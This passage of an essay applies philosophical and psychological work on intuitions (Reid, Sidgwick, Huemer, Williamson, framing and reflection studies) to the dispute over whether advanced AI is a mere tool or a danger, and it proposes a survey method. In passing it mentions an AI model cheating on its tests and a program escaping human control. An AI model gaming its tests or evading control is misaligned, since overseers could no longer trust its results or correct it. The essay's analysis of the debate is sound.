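He also recommended ridicule for exposing absurdities. Neither ridicule nor the search for absurd consequences helps much in a standoff, because each side already finds the other's conclusion absurd. A joke that compares AI to a toaster works only on people who think the two are alike. The consistency check is more useful because it exposes double standards. Someone who dismisses warnings about superintelligent AI because nobody has seen such a system has no better basis for confidence that people would control it. But the check does not show whether the warnings are correct.

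Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) sets four conditions that an apparently self-evident claim must meet to deserve the highest certainty people can attain. The claim must use clear and precise terms, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with other claims of the same kind, and other people must not deny it. Reflection matters because people can mistake custom for insight. Sidgwick observed that they often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as what is right, and have to think before they notice that the rules of politeness are only custom. When he applied his conditions to everyday morality, he found that nearly everyone accepts its rules while they are vague, but that agreement disappears when someone makes them precise, much as it does with slogans about tools and danger.

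His conditions cannot break a tie, because conflicting intuitions all fail the last two. But he added that if someone contradicts me, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in their judgement than in mine, comparing the two leaves me temporarily neutral. A tie-breaker is a way to look for a reason to suspect one side more than the other.

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, looked for reasons of this kind in ethics. Sceptics argue that culture, evolution, emotion and self-interest distort moral intuitions, and that the intuitions do not fit together. Huemer replied that each distortion pushes in a particular direction, so some intuitions are more suspect than others. He recommended relying on a large body of intuitions that support one another, and distrusting any that are peculiar to one culture or flatter it, favour behaviour that helps people reproduce, or favour the person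 who has them.

Huemer distinguished between rebutting and undercutting an intuition. If someone learns that culture or evolution produced her feeling that incest is wrong, this undercuts the feeling by giving her a reason not to rely on it. It does not rebut the feeling, because it gives her no reason to think that incest is permissible. Similarly, evidence that people's fear of AI came from films would weaken the support for the intuition that AI is dangerous, but it would not show that AI is safe.

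Huemer also thought that how far to trust an intuition depends on how general it is. People accept generalisations that have exceptions because they think only of typical cases. For example, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This fails if two assassins shoot at the same man and the first bullet to arrive kills him, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway. Huemer considered intuitions of middling generality the least trustworthy, because they are specific enough to attract bias and general enough to have exceptions that nobody has thought of. Both AI intuitions are at about this level. "Software is a tool" seems right to someone thinking of spreadsheets, and "things that outmatch us are dangerous" to someone thinking of invading armies.

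Each of the four tests has relatives in these older lists.

| Test | Reid | Sidgwick | Huemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Define words precisely | Use clear and precise terms | Notice when irrelevant details, such as distance, change an intuition |
| Reflection | Honestly re-examine principles held for years | Reflect carefully | Look for counterexamples |
| Independence | Prefer beliefs that appear before teaching | Separate intuitions from familiar opinions | Look for agreement among many separate intuitions |
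| Explanation | Look for a prejudice that could explain general agreement | Look for a feeling or custom behind the intuition | Look for a bias from culture, evolution or self-interest |

The four tests leave out general consent, which Reid and Sidgwick both valued. Reid likened its value to the confidence a mathematician gains when able colleagues find no mistake in a new proof. He thought universal agreement should carry authority "unless we can show some prejudice, as universal as the consent is", that might have caused it. Even experts disagree about AI, falling into two camps. Reid relied on consent only where everyone is a competent judge, and accepted that on harder subjects most people follow a few. A majority would still be some evidence if its members had reached their views separately, but if a thousand people got an opinion from the same book or film, their agreement is closer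 in weight to one person's opinion than to a thousand independent ones.

Neither intuition is indispensable in practice, either. Programmers could hardly work without expecting programs to follow their code, and nobody would survive long without some wariness of stronger rivals. Everyday life therefore supports both habits of thought, but it does not yet require anyone to hold a belief about agents that outmatch people. A belief can also be useful without being true. Reid could more easily infer truth from usefulness because he thought that God had given people faculties that do not deceive them.

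### Justification that everyone can use

The newcomer lacks what Williamson calls a public justification. It must be available to everybody in the debate and objective enough to support one side's disputed premise more than the other's. Appeals to intuition, evidence or truth don't provide one, because the other side disputes them.

Both sides can check a mathematical proof, but it usually supports a step they already agree on. In 1946 Richard Cox argued from some "common-sense" conditions that reasonable degrees of belief must behave like probabilities. His proof was invalid, and a later repair needed stronger conditions, including one that requires a person to have infinitely many different degrees of belief. The conclusion now provably follows from the conditions, but anyone who dislikes it can reject a condition. Similarly, a theorem that obedient agents are harmless would support only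 the conditional that both sides already accept. A further argument for the disputed premise only shifts the dispute to that argument's own premises, unless both sides accept them.

Williamson proposes two remedies. The first is to appeal to what he calls normal informal standards of what is reasonable, meaning widely followed norms. His main example is a standoff about probability. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to exactly that degree, unless she has other information that bears on it. Under the much more controversial Principle of Indifference, someone with no evidence about a simple claim should believe it to degree one half. *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference* (Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues, 2015) argues that anyone who accepts the Principal Principle must accept a version of the Principle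 of Indifference.

A story about goats shows how the argument works. A farmer knows that the next goat in her herd, Ashley, has a 0.7 chance of being brown. She has no evidence about the colour of another goat, Francis. Let f be her confidence that Francis is brown. The argument needs two assumptions:

- If she learns only that Francis is brown, she should stay at 0.7 for Ashley.
- If she learns only that the two are either both brown or both not brown, she should also stay at 0.7 for Ashley.

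The assumption about learning Francis's colour makes the two colours independent for her. She therefore gives "both brown" a probability of 0.7f and "neither brown" a probability of 0.3(1 − f). When she learns that one of these is the case, her confidence that Ashley is brown becomes

0.7f / [0.7f + 0.3(1 − f)]

This equals 0.7 only if f is 0.5. With f at 0.9 it would be about 0.95. So if she accepts both assumptions, she must be exactly undecided about Francis, as the Principle of Indifference requires.

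People who reject the Principle of Indifference can take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Williamson reads critics such as Richard Pettigrew roughly this way. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes the derivation, and *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible* makes the stronger claim in its title.

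To break the deadlock, Williamson turns to questionnaires. Lewis had defended his Principal Principle by asking how strongly a person should believe that a coin will land heads if she is sure it is fair. Nearly everyone would answer 50%. Williamson and two colleagues wrote similar questions about goats, with answers that support both assumptions. He suggests that norms of this kind became established because they help people survive or reach their goals, perhaps by leading them to true beliefs, so it is reasonable to follow them unless there is evidence against them. On his view, the Principal Principle is by far the best exact statement of these norms within standard Bayesian theory, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Many people accept the Principle of Indifference, so rejecting it is not a norm, and the critics must find further support.

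The goat example is not entirely neutral, because Williamson published the original argument with three others and the questionnaire already has its answers filled in. After learning that the goats match, a farmer should stay at 0.7 only if she was exactly undecided about Francis beforehand, so a critic who doubts the Principle of Indifference also has reason to doubt that answer. Williamson accepts that which norms people follow is an empirical question, and that answering it may require a proper survey.

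His other remedy is argument by interpretation, in which a premise gives a vague concept an exact meaning and anyone who rejects that meaning has to offer a better one. The proof about goats assumes that degrees of belief are probabilities, and Williamson defends this by interpreting a degree of belief as a fair betting rate. If you believe to degree 0.7 that it will rain, you consider 70p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If you also believe to degree 0.7 that it will not rain, you would pay £1.40 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays £1, and lose 40p whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If rational people avoid sure losses, their degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

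A critic can point out that real people buy and sell bets at different prices. Williamson answers that a theory with two prices is more complicated and gives weaker results, and that the gap between the prices may measure dislike of risk rather than strength of belief. The critic is now comparing definitions on their merits, which is better than simply denying the conclusion.

### Trying both remedies on AI

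A questionnaire about AI might begin with a familiar case, such as "How confident should you be that a spreadsheet will do what its makers intended?" Most people would probably answer "very", apart from the odd bug. It might then ask, "How should you feel about a much stronger group that wants what you have and that you cannot restrain?" Most would probably answer "worried". Each side can cite one of these answers as a normal standard.

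Neither answer is about software that outmatches people. Williamson allows that an ordinary standard may be only a rule of thumb, reliable in usual circumstances but not in exceptional ones, and machines that are better than people at nearly everything would be exceptional. He also suggests asking what ordinary standards favour when someone presses for an opinion. In his view, they favour the common-sense reply to the sceptic, because it would seem unreasonable to refuse to admit that you know your own hand is in front of you. Refusing to take a position on superintelligence would not seem unreasonable in the same way. A survey might still find that ordinary standards favour one AI intuition, but we would then need evidence that those standards are any guide to such an unfamiliar case.

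Argument by interpretation does not break the tie either, because the disputed premise about AI is a forecast. Calling a degree of belief a betting rate proposes a meaning for the term, which people can judge by whether it is exact, simple and useful. "Agents of this kind will do only what people intend" is a prediction about machines, and no definition can make it true. Karnofsky's definition of a tool as a program that only advises its user is exact and useful, but a company can still build something else. Interpretation helps mainly with the shared conditional, where a precise meaning for "tool" can show whether tools are harmless.

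### Who has to prove what

Many people would settle the dispute with a rule about the burden of proof, but such rules sound fair only until someone has to decide whom they apply to. The tool side wants whoever makes an extraordinary claim to prove it, while the danger side wants whoever builds something to prove it safe.

What counts as extraordinary depends on whether AI belongs with spreadsheets or with powerful rivals, which is roughly what the two sides disagree about. A program that escapes human control would be extraordinary compared with the software people have used so far. It would also be extraordinary for people to build something much more capable than themselves and keep it obedient indefinitely.

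The builder's rule has the same weakness. Society expects builders to prove safety when their products might do serious harm. In many countries a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, but a calculator app needs no such proof, and the tool side can answer that AI is more like the calculator. The tool side can also apply the rule to its opponents. Halting a useful technology could do harm too, so perhaps the people who want to halt it should have to prove that doing so is safe.

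Each rule rests on the sound idea that an initially improbable claim needs strong evidence. If a claim's probability is 1%, evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises that probability only to about 9%. But a person in a real tie finds the two intuitions about equally probable, so she can't require strong evidence from one side and let the other win by default.

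The builder's rule is based on how bad a mistake would be. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad, not because most defendants are innocent. Similarly, someone who gives an AI disaster a probability of only 5% might still want builders to prove that their systems are safe. She would be deciding what to do while the question is open, which doesn't require trusting the danger intuition more than the tool intuition. So both rules fail as tie-breakers between the intuitions. The demand for proof of extraordinary claims doesn't apply to both sides in the same way until they agree on what is extraordinary, and the builder's rule has no bearing on which intuition is true.

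### When someone rejects the test

Better tie-breakers face a more general problem, which is that the losing side can reject any test. Suppose a test implies that the tool intuition is unreliable. Someone who is sure of that intuition can answer with a Moorean shift, arguing that because the intuition is reliable, the test must be no good. The danger side can do the same when it loses. A further test meant to show that the first one works can be rejected in the same way, and this can go on forever.

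Williamson admits that the problem affects his own proposal. He argues that ordinary standards have authority and that philosophers can therefore break some deadlocks. An opponent can insist that nobody can break them, and infer that ordinary standards have no such authority. Williamson replies that he only needs to shift the burden of proof, not refute the opponent. If ordinary standards support only one side's premise, the other side can no longer just deny the conclusion and has to give a public justification of its own. He concedes that his reasoning is circular, since he relies on ordinary standards to show that people should rely on them. He offers it to explain why the method would work rather than to convert its critics, and points out that many good explanations succeed only if they are true.

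Williamson is right that shifting the burden is enough for the newcomer, who needs a reason to lean one way but doesn't need a refutation. His defence of the circularity is less convincing, because the rule "Trust the experts on my side" also supports itself if those experts recommend trusting them. Ordinary standards are better because uncommitted people already use them and can check them, and that advantage doesn't depend on the circular argument.

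Philosophers who study intuitions face the same circularity. Huemer's *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* starts from the puzzle that philosophers cannot do without intuitions but cannot fully trust them either. Huemer quotes Sharon Street, who compares moral reflection to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. He answers with a story about a detective who interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two who have not spoken to each other give the same six-character number plate, and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be fairly sure of the plate on which two agree, because the probability that any two of the six would guess the same wrong plate is about one in 145 million.

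Imperfect tests can support one another in the same way, though much less strongly, because there are far fewer possible test results than number plates. If four worthless tests each favoured a side at random, all four would favour the same side one time in eight.

Anyone who rejects a test also has to justify rejecting it, as Reid's consistency check shows. Jurors trust a witness less if she changes her story whenever a lawyer rewords the question. Someone who relies on that standard in court, but drops it when it counts against her own view of AI, should explain why the cases differ. She may have a good explanation, since a test that works for memories of a robbery may not work for forecasts about technology. But she has to give a reason about the test, which other people can examine, rather than repeat that her intuition is true.

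The Moorean shift is also unavailable to the person who most needs a tie-breaker, because she can reject a test this way only if she is surer of an intuition than of the test. Suppose a legislator notices that the two intuitions conflict and now gives each a probability of just under one half. She is not sure enough of either to reject a test she finds plausible. Someone who was never torn between the intuitions, because she is 99% sure that software is a tool, can still reject the test, and may be reasonable to do so if the test is weak.

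## Testing each intuition under different descriptions

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 out of 100 die. If the patient would agree after hearing the first and refuse after hearing the second, her decision depends on the wording, since the facts are the same, and one of her two answers is a mistake. We can use the reframing test to check an intuition for the same weakness. If people's answers change when only the wording or the order of presentation does, their judgement depends on something other than the facts.

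Psychologists call such a change a framing effect. The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*). A second group read the same two options described by the number of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

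The order in which people consider cases can affect their judgments as much as the wording does. In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. Most people think it is wrong to push the man, and many think it is fine to flip the switch. But people who have just thought about Push judge flipping the switch more harshly than people who see Switch first.

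### How much instability is too much

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, used results like these against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgements are justified without support from any other belief. His argument has five steps, which in simplified form are:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
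2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in some circumstances, they are unreliable there.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

The second step relies on consistency. Someone who would call it wrong to flip the switch when the question mentions killing one man, but right when it mentions saving five, must be wrong at least once, and we can see this without knowing the moral truth. Sinnott-Armstrong did not set an exact limit on acceptable error, but he thought that a process that goes wrong at least half the time is unreliable. He also thought that a belief is unjustified if the person holding it should put the probability of error as high as 0.45.

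Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the argument needs the probability that a person would have given the opposite answer if only the frame had been different, and that Sinnott-Armstrong never supplied it. Framing might affect an intuition and still change very few people's answers.

She estimated this by subtraction. Suppose 90% of one group call an action right under frame A and 20% of another group call it right under frame B. She would then expect 20 people in every 100 to call it right under both frames, 10 to call it wrong under both, and the other 70 to change their answer.

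In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, participants read about a man called Nick who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. When they first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. By subtraction, the order decided the answer for 22% of people and made no difference to the other 78%.

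Demaree-Cotton collected thirty statistically significant effects of this kind. On average, 80% of answers would have stayed the same, ranging from 60% to 96%. She was inclined to think 80% is enough to give an intuition some initial justification, though she admitted her own intuition about this was not very strong. She also expected people's answers to be more stable on everyday moral questions than on strange dilemmas, because earlier research had found framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, such as those about abortion.

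Her 80% measures consistency, not accuracy. People whose answers depend on the frame are wrong under one of the two frames, so if they meet each equally often, they are wrong half the time. If 20% of people change their answers, the overall error rate is therefore at least 10%. Guaranteeing Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% would require 90% of people to change their answers. The 80% who never change their answers could also all be wrong, so framing studies can put a lower limit on error but not an upper one.

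McDonald and colleagues, one of whom is Sinnott-Armstrong, object to the subtraction. Different people saw each frame, so the difference between the groups shows only the net change. The car experiment would produce the same percentages if 22 people in 100 changed their answers in one direction and nobody in the other, or if 34 changed in one direction and 12 in the other, for a total of 46. The share of people whose answers stay the same could be anything from 54% to 78%, and Demaree-Cotton's method always gives the highest figure that fits the data.

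The remedy is to show the same people both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this with four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

### What the combined studies show

McDonald and colleagues also combined the results of 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. They looked only at frames that describe the same outcome positively or negatively, such as lives saved or lives lost. When each person saw only one frame, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. That is roughly the difference between 50% of one group agreeing with a claim and about 69% of the other group agreeing.

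That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the data, and suspiciously many results fell just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. A statistical correction that added 93 presumed missing results lowered the average to 0.22. An effect of that size would raise agreement from 50% to about 59%.

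The disease problem and its close variants supplied about 85% of the results in one of the paper's comparisons, so the average is much weaker evidence about other kinds of judgement. The original disease problem also produced a somewhat larger effect than the other scenarios, 0.55 against 0.46. Demaree-Cotton had left the disease problem out, on the grounds that choosing a programme is different from judging what is morally right. So researchers disagree about how fragile moral intuitions are partly because they disagree about which experiments are relevant.

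The two sides also disagree about how much a small effect matters. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argued in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, a reply to a critic, that framing effects would be a problem even if, as the critic thought, they were small and affected only a minority of moral judgements. According to the 2021 paper, this is because moral mistakes can be very serious, so even a modest error rate may be too high to accept without independent confirmation.

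Someone using reframing as a tie-breaker can avoid most of this argument, because she only has to find out whether one intuition changes more than the other under the same test. She doesn't have to decide whether an 80% rate of unchanged answers is good enough.

### Do experts give steadier answers?

Both sides of the AI dispute have experts who might say that changes of wording mislead only amateurs. Philosophers made a similar claim about themselves, known as the expertise defence. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, explains that until the early 2010s nearly all the experiments had used people without philosophical training, so defenders could say the results did not apply to professionals.

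In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by about the same amount. In one comparison that Demaree-Cotton reports for the whole sample, 54% of participants rated killing as a side effect and killing as a means as morally equal when the side-effect case came first, and 70% did when it came second.

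The order of the cases even affected which principles the philosophers accepted. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), a blog post about the experiment, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favored the same response, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Schwitzgebel suspected that the order had influenced how many of the philosophers judged the cases, and that they had then picked a principle to fit their judgments.

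Critics could still say that these philosophers had answered too quickly or had no settled opinion, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed a harder test. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other trolley case, either Push or a version called Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Participants then answered two questions modelled on the disease problem, one about lives saved and one about deaths.

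| Question | Result in one version | Result in the other |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is flipping the switch, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad)? | 3.2 if Switch came first | 4.2 if it came second |
| How many rated Push and Switch as equally bad? | 24% if Switch came first | 45% if Push came first |
| How many rated Drop and Switch as equally bad? | 46% if Switch came first | 70% if Drop came first |
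| How many philosophers chose the gamble? | 79% if the question mentioned deaths | 32% if it mentioned lives saved |
| How many non-philosophers chose the gamble? | 83% if the question mentioned deaths | 43% if it mentioned lives saved |

The last two rows use only the first disaster question each person answered.

The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to think about how they would respond to other descriptions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This raised the median time on the first trolley case from 49 seconds to 98 and lowered the overall share who rated the two trolley cases as equally bad from 54% to 39%. But the order and framing effects were no smaller. A minute and a half is a short time to think about a moral question, and the next test covers whether longer reflection would help.

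Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, did no better. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the trolley cases equally bad when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

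The earlier effect of order on philosophers' acceptance of the Doctrine of the Double Effect did not reappear. This time 59% accepted it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Switch second. So there is stronger evidence that framing affects judgements about particular cases than that it affects general principles. Both AI intuitions are general claims, so they may be steadier than the trolley results would suggest. Still, if a programmer or a safety researcher says that her view of AI doesn't depend on how the question is worded, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the philosophers who reported stable opinions were presumably sincere and framing affected them anyway.

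### Words and metaphors for AI

Experiments on trolleys and diseases cannot show which AI intuition is steadier. Langer and colleagues (2022) tested different names for AI in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In two studies with 397 and 622 participants, the name given to automated decision-making systems affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. The paper appeared before ChatGPT, when most people had much less experience of talking to an AI system, so the effects may now be larger or smaller.

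In *From Tools to Thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected more than 12,000 over 12 months and identified 20 common ones. During that year, the metaphors increasingly portrayed AI as human-like and warm. People's metaphors also helped predict whether they trusted AI and were willing to use it. But because participants picked their own metaphors, the study cannot show that a metaphor changes anyone's opinion. Someone may call AI a thief because they already resent AI companies.

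Neither study tested both the tool intuition and the danger intuition on the same people under matched descriptions, and the moral framing experiments weren't about AI. The studies show that the test is worth running, but they don't give its result.

### How to run the test

1. **Fix the facts.** Write a short paragraph that both sides accept as the case to judge. For example: "A company has trained a system with roughly today's methods. It is better than people at nearly every mental task. It works for weeks at a time and chooses its own steps. Its owners read its reports but do not approve each step."
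2. **Write matched descriptions.** Make copies of the paragraph and change only the name of the thing, so that one says "AI agent" and another says "software". A third copy that says "system" throughout gives a neutral comparison.
3. **Ask about both claims in other words.** The tool claim can be "It will do only what people intend", and the danger claim can be "It will pose a danger of its own". Asking "Is it a tool?" would be a bad question, because people who had just read the word "tool" might only repeat it.
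4. **Measure the spread.** Decide at random which description each person reads first and which claim she answers first. The spread of an intuition is the difference between the shares of people who agree with it under the two descriptions.
5. **Show the same people the other description later.** Count everyone who changes her answer, in either direction. Give some people the same description twice, because a few will change their minds even when the wording stays the same, and that number has to come off the total.
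6. **Compare the two intuitions.** The one that changes less does better on this test.

The order of the two claims matters because of the shared conditional. Someone who has just agreed that the system will do only what people intend may then, to be consistent, deny that it is dangerous. Similarly, people who had condemned pushing the man later judged flipping the switch more harshly. If half the participants answer the claims in each order, the pressure to be consistent affects answers to both claims.

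A person on her own can try a rougher version by writing down her answers to one description and answering the other a week later. She will probably remember her first answers, so she would learn more by giving the two descriptions to friends who haven't discussed the question.

### An invented example

Suppose that a survey produced the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Agree when the text says "agent" | Agree when it says "software" | Spread |
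|---|---|---|---|
| Danger claim | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Tool claim | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

Support for both claims depends on the wording, but support for the danger claim depends on it more, so the test mildly favours the tool intuition. The word "software" also turns a clear majority for the danger claim into a minority, while the tool claim keeps a majority under both descriptions. Whether a claim keeps its majority depends partly on how much support it started with, so the spread in support between descriptions is the better measure.

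The ten-point gap between the spreads might also be due to chance in who took part. If each of the four percentages came from a separate group of 100 people, the margin of error on the gap would be about 18 points, and the survey would show almost nothing. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 6 points, and the gap would probably be real.

Even a large survey of separate groups would not show how many individuals change their answers. By the same arithmetic as in the car experiment, a drop from 70% to 45% could mean that anywhere from 25% to 85% of people change their answers to the danger claim. For the tool claim, the range is 15% to 65%. These ranges overlap, so the tool intuition could be the less stable one. The procedure therefore includes showing both descriptions to the same people.

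In the table, 70% of people accept the danger claim under "agent" and 60% accept the tool claim. That adds up to 130%, so at least 30% must accept both, and under "software" at least 20% must. Anyone who accepts both claims and the shared conditional is contradicting herself, probably without noticing. The researcher could point out the conflict to these people and ask again. If most of them then gave up the same claim whichever description they had read, that would be a better reason to trust the claim they kept than a ten-point difference in spread.

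### How the test can mislead

A change of wording may also change the facts people think they are judging. "Agent" suggests something that pursues goals and acts without asking, while "software" could mean a spreadsheet. A reader who becomes more worried at the word "agent" may be drawing a sensible conclusion from it. Demaree-Cotton raises a similar objection to experiments that replace "Jim" with "you" in a moral dilemma, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

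The psychologist David Mandel raised this difficulty for the disease problem itself. People might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. They could then reasonably prefer the certain programme in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that if this were the explanation, the wording should have had the same effect in the second question as in the first. Instead, people's second answers moved towards the answers others had given under the opposite wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that there may be other ways to interpret the effects as rational.

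With AI, it is best to state the relevant facts in every description, such as that the system works for weeks and chooses its own steps, so that readers have less need to guess them from its name. The researcher can then ask a factual question, such as whether the system needs approval for each step, and look separately at the people who answered correctly. If they still worry more about an "agent" than about "software", the name is probably influencing them for some reason other than those facts.

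This test only works if the two sides can agree on the facts. The tool side may object that "agent" makes a program sound alive, while the danger side may object that "software" hides what makes the system dangerous. Either side could also win unfairly by choosing the words, since comparing "software" with "digital mind" will probably shake the danger intuition more than comparing "AI system" with "AI model". Each side should write half the descriptions and be able to veto the other's before anyone sees the results.

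Both intuitions may also change by about the same amount, which leaves the tie in place. If both change a lot, the newcomer has less reason to rely on either and should take more seriously the possibility that both claims are false. If both change only a little, she has learned only that people's answers don't depend much on these particular words.

Finally, people can be consistently wrong. For centuries nearly everyone believed that the sun goes round the earth, and rewording the question would not have changed that much. The trolley experiments give a disputed modern case. Judgements about Push change less with the order of presentation than judgements about Switch do, and most people steadily judge that pushing the man is wrong. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right action is the one with the best overall results, may regard that as a steady mistake. If an intuition does depend on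 the wording, this undercuts it, in Huemer's sense, but does not show that it is false.

Strongly held attitudes resist framing, so the test can also favour an intuition just because its holders made up their minds long ago. A programmer who has said for twenty years that software is a tool, and a campaigner who has warned about AI for just as long, may each keep the same answer under every description. A survey with more people like the programmer would make the tool intuition look steadier than the danger intuition, and one with more people like the campaigner would do the opposite. It is better to run the test on people who have not yet taken a side.

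## Testing whether each intuition survives reflection

Someone can give the same answer under every description simply because she has never thought about the question. The reflection test therefore checks whether people keep an intuition after calm, informed thought about the reasons against it. If they do, it is a considered judgement. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* gives the example of a person who has a feeling about how much money to give, then wonders whether it is enough and whether she can afford it. Thinking it over may confirm her first impulse or change it. Many philosophers regard reflection as an essential second check on their own intuitions too.

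### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls made considered judgements the starting point for ethics. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) sets out conditions that a moral judgement must meet before anyone builds a theory on it. The judge must know the facts, have nothing to gain or lose from the answer, and feel certain of it. The judgement must also be stable, meaning that competent judges reach the same one in similar cases at other times. Rawls wanted to keep the judgements that haste, fear and self-interest are least likely to distort.

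In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a way to test intuitions. A person begins with judgements she is sure of, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and looks for general principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she can change either one. She goes back and forth until her principles and judgements fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A new case or argument can later upset it. Philosophers call the equilibrium wide if she has also considered rival principles and the arguments for them, and narrow if she has only made her own views consistent.

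Both sides of the AI dispute can reach an equilibrium, because each intuition is consistent with the shared conditional. A programmer who reads that a model cheated on its tests can give up the tool intuition, or keep it and decide that the model's makers had in effect told it to cheat.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more general objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Suppose a man judges, on reflection, that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He is calm and certain, and he adjusts his other beliefs until everything fits. He has followed the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, but his conclusion is unreasonable because the judgement he started from was. So it matters whether the starting points are reasonable, and a person's confidence in them doesn't show that they are.

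A defender of Rawls can reply that anyone who seriously considered the arguments against random killing would give it up. That is a prediction about how reflection affects people, and psychologists have tested similar predictions.

### What a minute of thought does

Some philosophers dismiss experiments on intuitions because participants answer without the careful reflection that philosophy relies on. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) call this the reflection defence. They tested its assumption that reflection will move people's answers closer to what most philosophers think.

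In their first case, Wanda reads the time off a station clock. The clock broke days ago but happens to show the right time when she looks. Most philosophers say that she doesn't know what time it is, while many other people say that she does. The researchers gave one group the story without any special instructions and tried to make four other groups think harder:

- One group had to wait 40 seconds before answering.
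- One group expected double pay for the "right" answer.
- One group expected to have to explain their answers in detail.
- One group solved a small mathematical puzzle first.

None of this made a significant difference among the 179 participants. People who answered slowly, or who said they enjoyed analytic thinking, gave much the same answers as everyone else. But when the researchers repeated part of the experiment with 264 people, the offer of money made them more likely to say that Wanda knows the time, which moved them away from the philosophers' answer.

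Another case was about Kate, who has studied hard for a history exam but goes blank when asked what year Queen Elizabeth died. She settles without much conviction on 1603, which is correct. Participants were more willing to say that Kate knew the answer than that she believed it, although most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Again, the prompts to reflect made no significant difference. After five studies with more than 1,800 participants, Kneer and colleagues concluded that people who try to reflect carefully make the same judgements as people who don't.

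These experiments are stronger evidence against an effect of quick reflection than against an effect of reflection in general. The longest wait was 60 seconds, and the researchers calculated that their Wanda and Kate studies could easily have missed a small effect. As in the car experiment, each person answered only once, so equal numbers of changes in each direction would have cancelled out.

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen thinks real reflection requires a conversation in which someone varies the examples and draws out what each answer implies. Kneer and colleagues reply that the stricter the definition of reflection, the less likely philosophers' own judgements are to meet it. They are probably right, but a demanding form of reflection could still be the better test.

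Confidence may help predict which intuitions will last. Jennifer Cole Wright (2010), in *On Intuitional Stability*, showed people cases in different orders. The order affected their answers to borderline cases but not to clear ones, and they were more confident about the clear ones. People therefore seem to have some sense of which of their judgements are unstable. That sense can't be very reliable, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found framing effects just as large in philosophers who had said their opinions were stable.

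### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organised something much closer to Kauppinen's conversation. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

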